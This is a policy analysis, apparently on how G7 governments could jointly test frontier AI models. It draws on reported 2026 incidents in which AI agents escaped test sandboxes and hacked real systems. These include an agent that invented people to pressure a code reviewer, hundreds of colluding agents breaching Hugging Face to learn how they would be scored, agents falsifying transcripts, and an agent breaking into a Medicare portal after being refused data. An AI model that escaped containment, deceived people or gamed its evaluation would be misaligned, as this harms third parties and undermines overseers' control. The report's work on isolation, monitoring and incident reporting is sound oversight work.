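Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, in which a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Irregular's engineers normally check for such overlaps but missed this one because few people knew of the site. Anthropic's account suggests a wider fault, because its three cases came from three different scenarios and the matching name explains only one of them. All three involved an internet connection that nobody had noticed.

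Such failures are rare, which makes them hard to spot. Anthropic found six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a release, often in 48 to 72 hours. If each run independently had that chance of going wrong, 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of producing at least one break-in. This estimate is rough because four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so the failures may not be independent.

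Sharing a contractor had one advantage. Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing about the problem from Anthropic, whereas separate contractors might never have shared the information. But a G7 system that sent all its cyber tests to one company would expose every member to that company's mistakes.

### UK AISI's own tests

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure, UK AISI started a cyber test with the internet connected and the developers' cyber filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the test compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

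In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people online to pressure the reviewer, who refused to approve the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because the institute had no system for watching this test as it ran.

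OpenAI (2026) says UK AISI informed it on 3 August, six days after the discovery. The institute also notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing its report, and worked with GitHub to warn the users the agents had approached.

Unlike the internet connection in Irregular's environments, this one was deliberate, because UK AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools. It did not tell them what they were forbidden to do online. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it was too slow to reconsider as models improved. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and the institute is introducing live monitoring. A faulty prompt had also led some agents to believe that their task couldn't be solved in the intended way, so the institute is adding extra checks that tasks can be.

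Government ownership alone would not make a new public facility safe. It would have less experience than UK AISI, which is probably the most experienced public institute in the G7, and it might face the same pressure to make its tests realistic.

### What METR was allowed to investigate

During its own inquiry, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. They spent six days at the company over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

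In July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. After investigating, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test would be scored. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their reason to attack.

METR took no fee, though the investigators used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the basic terms of the work. The investigators could say whether the removals mattered, and they stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they had noted it.

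The scope was narrower than a government would want. It covered 26 June to 13 July and seven agreed questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had investigated, so the public has only OpenAI's own account of why its staff let the test continue on 27 June.

The evidence had limits too. OpenAI first supplied about 285 selected transcripts, then increased the total to about 1,300 after the investigators pointed out gaps. That was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

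According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the team got transcripts and spoke to nine researchers, but it could not run the main model.

A G7 standard could require this fuller access after any serious breach and let someone other than the developer set the scope of the investigation. It would also need more investigators. Anthropic and UK AISI both asked METR to review their incidents, so one small organisation may end up examining all three. Another country's public institute could do some of this work. For example, INESIA could review a breach at UK AISI.

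### What a minimum standard would need

In August OpenAI said it would bring together national institutes, evaluators and other developers to improve how they run high-risk tests. It planned to review its own rules on scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring, when to stop, and whom to notify. This list would be a good start for the G7, but it leaves out liability and staff clearance.

#### Isolation

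Tests of agents should run without internet access unless the evaluator can explain why the result would be useless without it. The evaluator could often download the necessary tools beforehand and place copies inside the simulation. Where a live connection is unavoidable, the agents should be able to reach only a short list of approved addresses.

Someone also has to check that the isolation works. Anthropic believes that checking every route to the internet before its tests began would have helped expose the fault. Before each set of runs, evaluators should repeat that check and confirm again that no fictional company shares its name with a real one, because people keep registering new websites.

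These checks would probably have prevented most of the break-ins from Irregular's environments, but not the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested its barriers, and the agents got past them by using flaws nobody knew about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside a test. The standard should therefore require at least two independent barriers, so that one unknown flaw is not enough to let an agent out. It should also require evaluators to tell the model which systems are off limits and let it stop when a task is impossible, which may reduce escape attempts but cannot replace the barriers.

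#### Logging

Evaluators should keep complete records somewhere the agents can't reach. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, mostly as experiments. Records also need to last. Anthropic could find a break-in from April only because it still had the transcripts in July.

Somebody has to watch the test while it runs, which is difficult because, as Irregular points out, ordinary security software treats nearly everything in a hacking test as suspicious. Monitoring is simpler in an isolated test, where any connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the agent is doing with it. This is another reason to keep tests offline, because if the agent can reach the internet, a monitor has to distinguish a harmless download from an attack.

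#### Authority to stop

The standard should name a person on duty who can end a test without asking the team that wants the results. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a sensible model because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. Many G7 tests would involve a developer, a contractor and a public institute. Any of them should be able to stop a run, but all three should have to agree to restart it. These rules would cause some unnecessary delays, and a developer could abuse them to escape an unwelcome test, so the institute should publish the reason for every stop that lasts more than a few days.

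#### Notice to victims

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. Anthropic took three days to contact its victims after identifying the incidents, and one had not replied by the time Anthropic published. Stolen passwords may still work during such a delay. A reasonable rule would give evaluators 24 hours to notify a victim after identifying it, even if they don't yet know how the breach happened. If the victim did not reply, the evaluator could ask the cybersecurity agency in the victim's country, such as Germany's BSI or Italy's ACN, to make contact. Telling other governments about the incident is a separate duty.

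#### Liability across borders

OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) describes Irregular as an Israeli startup. The developers whose models it tested are American, and a victim could be anywhere. If such a test damaged a hospital in Milan, the hospital might have to work out whether the developer or the contractor had left the connection open before it knew whom to sue, and in which country. That could be hard to establish. Anthropic, for example, attributes the open connection in its case to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic said it was working with the organisations it had reached to repair the damage, but its account does not mention compensation.

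The G7 can't create a common liability law, but its members can put conditions in their testing agreements. The developer could agree to compensate victims in any country, then recover the money from any contractor or institute at fault. It makes sense for developers to pay first because they can afford it and they profit from the model. They would have some reason to object to paying for a public institute's mistake, so governments should cover tests that their own institutes design and run. Without that commitment, a foreign victim of a public test might struggle to get compensation, because courts are often reluctant to hear claims against another state. Any legal protection for evaluators who publish critical findings in good faith should not extend to damage their tests cause.

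#### Clearance of staff

People who can switch off a model's safeguards could misuse it or help someone steal it. The standard should require background checks for them, a current list of who has access to which model, and a way to withdraw that access immediately. UK AISI was able to disable its staff's access to the most capable models on the day it found a problem.

Security clearance can help persuade developers and governments to let foreign testers in, but it would not have prevented any of the 2026 incidents, because no published account attributes one to a malicious employee. G7 members could accept one another's background checks for ordinary cyber tests and require full clearance only for tests that use classified material. Requiring full clearance for every test would exclude many of the few hundred specialists.

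### A shared facility or the developer's premises

Testing on the developer's premises makes leaks less likely and deep access easier, but it can put a dangerous test close to the systems the developer uses to build its models. On 19 July, agents under test gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A developer can avoid this by running tests on separate equipment, as Anthropic did with dedicated infrastructure that had no access to its sensitive systems. Outside evaluators would still depend on the developer to keep the records and stop the test.

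Evaluators from several countries could run dangerous tests in a shared secure facility that they control. Sharing the facility would also save money, as it does with a cyber range. The difficulty is connecting the model. If the developer sends a copy, the facility can cut every outside link, but it then holds an unreleased model that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal. If the model stays on the developer's servers and only its actions take place in the facility, there is less to steal, but the model could escape through the link between the two sites. Most developers would presumably insist on the second arrangement, so the link should carry only instructions to the model and its replies.

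A single facility would also repeat the problem with Irregular, since one faulty setting could affect every member's tests. After a breach it would have to close, perhaps just before an important release, and the G7 would have nowhere else to run the tests. If the facility were outside the United States, an American order blocking foreign access could leave it without the models it most needed to test.

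Two smaller sites would be safer than one large one if different teams built them. UK AISI could adapt its existing environment once it has finished its repairs, and CAISI could run the other site. If the United States stayed out, BSI's experience would make Germany a reasonable alternative. Before either site tested a new model, each team would use the most capable model available to try to break out of the other's site. Tests that require access to a model's internals but give it no tools could stay on the developer's premises.

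## Sharing findings and deciding what follows

Suppose UK AISI tests an unreleased model and finds that it can take over a company network far more reliably than its predecessor. Other G7 governments would want to know so they could warn their banks and hospitals. The developer would want time to strengthen its safeguards before anyone disclosed the finding, and someone would have to decide whether the model could go on sale. In 2026 the G7 had no agreed procedure for any of this, and only the EU had a law written for acting on such a finding.

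### Public, confidential and classified findings

Most test results can be public. If a model completes 20 steps of the 32-step attack, UK AISI can publish that number, the token budget and whether the safeguards were on, without helping an attacker. Outside researchers can then look for mistakes. The Hiroshima reports and the directory planned in the Paris call are both suitable places for such results.

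But a public record contains only what somebody has reported. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards publishes AI-generated summaries. One of these, *AI Cybersecurity Tools Pose Imminent Global Risk, Prompting Regulatory and Insurance Shifts* (OECD, 2026), dated 1 July, states that no major AI-driven cyber incident had yet occurred. Twelve days earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website without anyone noticing. The break-in was minor, so the summary may still have been right, but nobody could have checked it.

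Some findings should go to the other G7 governments but not to the public. Suppose INESIA discovers a way of wording requests that reliably gets past the safeguards of a model already on sale. If INESIA published the wording, people could use it immediately, but the German and Japanese institutes would need it to check whether other models have the same weakness. The governments could keep it confidential until the developer fixed the problem, then publish it. Each confidential finding should have a review date, because officials otherwise have little reason to release it.

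A few findings should stay in one country. If a British tester asks a model to correct a faulty procedure for growing a dangerous virus and the model succeeds, the record of the conversation will contain instructions for growing it. Britain could keep the record and tell its partners only the conclusion, for example that the model gives a novice substantial help and should not go on sale without working filters. The partners would have to take this on trust, unless Britain let a few of their security-cleared scientists read the record in London. Such visits would be easier to arrange with Canada and the United States, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Britain, than with the other four G7 members.

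### Warning others without helping attackers

In June 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, and its Five Eyes partners warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its first use in an attack (*Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). This makes it harder to choose between sharing warnings quickly and keeping them secret. If a warning about an unpatched flaw leaks, attackers can use the flaw sooner than they once could, but if governments hold the warning back, attackers who find the flaw themselves will also be quicker to use it.

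Governments can often warn each other quickly without exposing the victim by splitting a report in two. For example, an institute could tell its partners immediately that an agent had broken into a government statistics site after the site refused it data, so that every member could check its own sites. The institute could send the victim's name and the technical details once the victim had repaired the flaw.

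Developers may also object that a report would reveal trade secrets, but a warning rarely needs to explain how a company trained its model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how they use the agreement in practice, but a company willing to warn its competitors about a dangerous capability can't easily argue that a government mustn't know, and may object mainly because a government can punish it.

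Other governments seldom need weapons-related detail to act. They can ask a developer to strengthen its filters without knowing which step of a procedure the model corrected. An institute can therefore send its conclusion quickly and take longer to decide who may see the evidence.

### The Medicare breach

The Australian break-in shows where the delays arise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November 2026.

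On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told ASD and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out on 19 September.

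| Period | Length | Who knew | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Nobody, as far as is known | Closer monitoring of the agents |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI | A deadline for telling the victim |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI, then Services Australia and ASD | A contact point that alerts the whole government |

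A G7 channel linking only governments would hardly have helped, because no government knew about the incident before OpenAI's email arrived. At best, it would have shortened the last nine days. Only a duty on OpenAI to report within a fixed time of learning about the incident could have saved the four weeks before that. Under the 24-hour limit suggested earlier for victims of tests, Australia would have known by about 13 August. No reporting rule could have shortened the first period, when OpenAI itself didn't know.

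OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to learn more first. He now thought it better to tell people early, even with partial information, and to make sure several parts of the government were told, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

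Australia is not in the G7, so a members-only channel could have left it out even if OpenAI had reported promptly. But if OpenAI had told CAISI on 12 August, American officials could have contacted ASD through the Five Eyes the same day. Australia also belongs to the Network and has a cyber partnership with Japan, which the Prime Minister of Australia announced in *Cyber partnership with Japan*. A victim in Brazil might have had none of these links. G7 members should therefore agree to warn the victim's government whether or not it is a member, and keep a list of contacts in as many countries as possible.

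Each member would also need one contact point that could reach its cybersecurity agency, its AI institute and its ministers at once. 春夏冬 similarly argues that Japan's ministries would have to settle how to work together before Japan could take part early in a G7 coordination group.

### What developers should have to report

Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare breach as "low", so OpenAI might not have had to report it under a rule that covered only serious damage. But the breach is important for judging the model because an agent broke into a government system after being refused data. The duty to report should therefore depend on what the model did, and it should cover near misses.

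*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends that developers define in advance which events count as incidents, as operators do in civil aviation and nuclear power. A developer would promptly notify a government agency of an incident, the agency would help contain it, and the developer would then improve its defences. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) raises further questions the G7 would have to answer, including who receives the reports, whether people can report anonymously, and what happens after a report comes in.

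Answering that last question badly could discourage reporting. A company will hesitate to give an early, incomplete account if a regulator can treat it as an admission of fault. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that a rapid review of the Medicare case recommended that the Australian government explore protections for companies that disclose incidents. These would be modelled on the government's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how officials can use what a company tells them about a cyberattack.

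The EU's experience suggests that a legal duty to report is necessary but not enough. Developers already have to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so, but she had no overall picture. Companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

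By the time of the Australian hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Each organisation knew about its own case. The Paris Peace Forum, which runs an international project on AI misuse, argues that countries can see the pattern only when they combine their evidence. Through a G7 channel, every member could pass on the reports it receives, using a common format and removing victims' names where necessary.

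### What the EU can do with a finding

The EU has the clearest powers to act on a test result. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can request documents and evaluate a model itself. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as the European Commission's *Article 93* sets out. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

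The Commission must carry out its own evaluation under Article 92 and find a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can ask a developer to mitigate a systemic risk. A worrying result from CAISI or UK AISI could give it a reason to start that evaluation, but could not replace it. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts, so it could ask another country's evaluator to repeat the test on its behalf.

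The law is less clear about models still being tested. After the summer's break-ins, the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but some lawyers doubted that the Act applied to a model not yet on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who replied that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The companies may challenge this reading in court.

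The dispute matters to a G7 scheme because pre-deployment tests examine models that are not yet for sale. If the official is right, the Commission may be unable to act on a bad result from a properly contained test until the developer releases the model in Europe. A developer that expected the Commission to act then might fix the problem before release. The Act does require developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development, so the Commission may have more power than the official suggested.

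The powers also take time to use. The Commission sent further questions on 6 November and received replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December, or possibly January. Although the enforcement powers began only in August, that would be at least five months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a developer can release several models in that time.

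*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to use the EU's full range of powers, up to removing a model from the market. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. A G7 testing scheme could supply some of that capacity.

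### The United States, Britain, Japan and Canada

None of the other four governments has a comparable law. In the United States, CAISI can tell a developer about a problem but can't order it to delay a release. The government has other powers, and its restriction on Anthropic's models in June was probably the most forceful action any G7 government took against a frontier model in 2026. However, the government imposed it on national security grounds, unconnected with any agreed test.

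Some American states go further on reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The law's definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a quiet break-in like the Medicare one would probably not count. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to argue for stronger requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty to notify, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

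UK AISI has no power to stop a release. Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI allows the government to investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but sets no penalties. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the session of Parliament ended in January 2025, and Canada appears to have no other law that would let it act on a frontier model's test results.

If all seven governments received the same alarming result, France, Germany and Italy could ask the Commission to order a recall, while Britain, Japan and Canada could do little more than contact the developer. Australia may soon have stronger powers than those three. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The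 government is also considering making it a criminal offence for a company that develops a model to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it from doing harm. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told the Guardian that criminal liability was necessary because the companies were too rich for fines to deter them. The government does not plan to introduce its bill until 2027.

### Why company thresholds don't match

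Where the law doesn't require a particular response to a finding, it is mostly up to the developer what happens next. Each leading company sets its own capability thresholds and decides for itself when a model has reached one.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level on its scale, for cyber capabilities. It started to release the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the full capabilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The company must then have safeguards during development as well as at release, but it may still release the model, which someone who knew only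 the word "Critical" might not expect.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers substantial help with known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with novel ones that could do far more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

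Astra's "Critical" rating and Mythos 5's rating below CB-2 don't show which model is more dangerous, because OpenAI was rating Astra's hacking and Anthropic was rating Mythos 5's help with weapons. A minister who heard only the labels could easily conclude that Astra was the more dangerous model. UK AISI's July test showed that Mythos 5 can also do harm by hacking.

The scales differ even where they cover the same danger. OpenAI has biological and chemical levels too, and its "High" level is fairly close to CB-1, since both concern help for people with basic technical training. But a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level by carrying out the whole process of making a known, regulated pathogen without human help. That alone would not put it over CB-2, because the weapon would not be novel.

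### What a common scale would require

The G7 would first have to define each level using the same danger and the same attacker. The scale needs separate levels for "helps a novice make a known biological weapon" and "helps an expert team make a new one". The G7 would also have to state what the model is compared with, since its help may be a large improvement on an internet search but not on last year's models.

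Next, it would have to tie each level to a test. A cyber level might require that a model, with its safeguards off and 100 million tokens per attempt, take over an unfamiliar simulated network at least half the time. Institutes would need to use networks of similar difficulty, or the same model could get different levels in London and Berlin.

The scale would also need a rule for uncertain results. In UK AISI's simulated attack, the plausible success rates for the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview were about 11–60% and 31–83%. Both versions would reach the level under a cautious rule, which requires only that the true success rate could plausibly be 50% or more, but not under a strict rule, which requires evaluators to be confident that it is at least 50%. The cautious rule is better for tests of severe dangers. It would give developers an incentive to ask for more attempts, but that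 is fine if they pay for the computing time.

Finally, the scale should describe only how dangerous a model could be and leave the response to each government, as the OECD's chemicals system does. The United States could then use the scale in voluntary testing and the EU could use it in enforcement. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* also argues that standardised evaluations can support both voluntary and mandatory systems. Developers could keep their own thresholds and report each model's level on the common scale alongside them.

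### Reports only, or agreed consequences

Governments could agree that results will inform each of them but trigger no automatic consequences. This could start soon, because it needs no new laws and fits the voluntary agreements that CAISI and UK AISI already have. Developers would probably be more open if a bad result led to a conversation instead of an automatic delay. OpenAI fixed the biological weaknesses that UK AISI found in GPT-5 without any legal order. Testing methods are also uncertain, so automatic penalties would sometimes fall on a safe model.

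However, a developer can ignore a report and release the model anyway, or give the evaluator less access next time. A system without consequences also works worst when a company is behind its competitors and has the most to lose from a delay. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) concludes that a standard with voluntary compliance is "only a suggestion". The commentary responds to a proposal for a US-led standards body that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made at Évian.

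Brookings cites two precedents from finance. The Financial Action Task Force blacklists countries that fall short of its standards, and national regulators enforce the Basel Committee's bank capital rules. Brookings wrongly says G7 leaders created the committee after the 2008 crisis (central bank governors founded it in 1974), but it is right about how the enforcement works. In both cases an informal body agrees on a standard, and others penalise those that don't meet it. The G7 could work the same way, but currently only the EU could enforce an AI standard by law. The financial standards also had American support.

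The EU creates a further difficulty because it attends G7 meetings and can also fine American companies. Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target them. If CAISI warned its partners about an American model and the Commission used the warning in a case against the developer, the US government might stop sending warnings. The members could agree that the Commission may treat a confidential warning as a reason to ask its own questions, but must gather its own evidence before it acts. This would delay enforcement a little, but the EU would give up fairly little, because the Commission already needs its own evaluation before it can require a developer to mitigate a systemic risk.

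The G7 could also begin with consequences that bind governments instead of developers. If an institute found that a model had reached an agreed level, it would have to warn the other members within 24 hours, and a second institute would repeat the test. The developer would have perhaps ten working days to explain in writing what it intended to do, and the institutes would publicly report any failure to reply. Until the model passed a new test of its safeguards, the seven governments would not buy it for sensitive uses such as defence and health. These promises would not stop a determined company from releasing a dangerous model to everybody else. But governments could probably keep most of them under their existing powers, and developers would know the consequences of a bad result before testing began.

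## Five ways to organise the system, compared

When a test goes badly, somebody has to call a second institute, chase the developer for a reply and warn the seven governments. Who does that depends on how the G7 organises the system. There are five main possibilities:

1. Common report: developers keep choosing their own evaluators, and the G7 agrees on how they report the results.
2. Shared testing: the public institutes divide the tests among themselves and accept one another's results.
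3. High-level group: a G7 group of senior officials commissions joint tests.
4. US-led body: an American-led coalition, or a body that AI companies pay for, tests on behalf of the allies.
5. New organisation: governments found a permanent international body with its own staff.

Most published proposals would put the United States in charge, partly because they came from the heads of the companies whose models need testing.

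### What the companies asked for

At the Évian lunch on 17 June 2026, Altman called for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" (Newsday, 2026), provide impartial analysis of what models can do, and give governments a place to work together. The executives discussed the possibility of the United States leading it, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

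At the lunch, Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, and Carney agreed that the United States could lead one, according to unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC, as relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei wanted the coalition to arrange access to frontier models, trade in chips without China, and cooperate against AI-assisted hacking and bioterrorism. Five days earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to switch off its newest models. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

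Amodei also told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Brookings interprets this as a plea against differing national rules, which would divide the companies' market. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that he meant democracies should stick together against authoritarian governments. If Axios is right, the seven allies could follow his advice by uniting against China and still test models in seven different ways.

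Altman gave more detail in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he now wanted a US-led forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that took part and followed its rules. That would give other governments a strong reason to join, since many of their citizens had just lost access to Anthropic's models. But it would also let whoever ran the forum threaten to cut those governments off. Altman modelled the forum partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can examine a nuclear plant far more easily than see what a company is training in a data centre.

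Hassabis published the most detailed plan on 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry would provide most of the funding. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would have seats on the board.

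The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. Developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with the national security tests. The body would consult developers about the tests at first, but would eventually write its own and keep them secret. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model from any country would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers. He hoped it would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

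Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which would have the power from its first day to block a release. The body Hassabis proposed would have to earn that power.

### From a federal regulator to an industry body

In July the Trump administration was considering a plan similar to Hassabis's. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. The reason for choosing the SEC may be legal, though a financial regulator seems an odd choice to supervise tests for biological weapons. Fortune (2026) notes that only the SEC has explicit authority in federal law to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

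The proposal stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it publicly. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

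SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also spell out what the companies must do to keep their existing safety promises. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some wanted it to add to CAISI's tests because people in the industry doubted that CAISI had enough money or expertise, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

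SAFA borrows FINRA's industry funding but not its government supervisor. Brookings had already warned against leaving the companies in charge. It advised the G7 to accept their offer of common standards only if governments and civil society helped write the standards and somebody enforced them. Brookings also wanted the standards to cover how companies treat competitors, for example whether they give others access to computing power. That may be good policy, but it has little to do with testing, and including it would probably make a G7 negotiation much longer.

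Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept that a body like FINRA could work but would split its job into three parts. Neutral funding would pay for writing the standards, and the companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Organisations with a record of serving the public, such as RAND, would run the evaluations. Each company would have to commit money and access together for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

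### Two proposals from researchers

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a body whose members would include AI developers and third-party evaluators. It would decide which evaluations matter most, delegate them to accredited evaluators, and coordinate the response to a dangerous result.

The consortium is meant to reduce the number of separate arrangements. Suppose six evaluators, three developers and seven governments all need to deal with one another. If each has a separate arrangement with every member of the other two groups, they need 81 arrangements (6 × 3 + 6 × 7 + 3 × 7). If each deals only with a central consortium, they need 16. This is a good argument for some kind of central contact point, but it doesn't show that developers should be members of the body that organises their tests.

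Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that would support one another:

- national regulation of frontier models, including independent tests before release
- an International AI Agency, which would check that countries enforced compatible rules
- a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced AI chips
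- a partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together

The agency would grow out of the Network. Its members would start with joint evaluations, later monitor whether countries met agreed standards, and eventually try out inspections of data centres.

Access to chips gives countries a reason to comply, which the G7's AI commitments lack. But the threat of losing access would work poorly against the United States, because American companies design most of these chips. Belfield also assumes that better models will keep needing much more computing power, and admits that his case would be far weaker if developers found ways around that need. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

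### One model and 30 days

Suppose an American developer plans to release a new model in 30 days. In the developer's own tests, the model takes over an unfamiliar simulated company network in most attempts. The 30-day window is realistic because the June executive order sought voluntary access to such models for up to 30 days before release, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*.

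A 30-day period has about 21 working days. If the developer gets ten of them to respond to a bad result, evaluators have 11 left for testing, about half the minimum in the EU's code of practice. Taking a week to decide who should test would use up nearly half of those 11 days.

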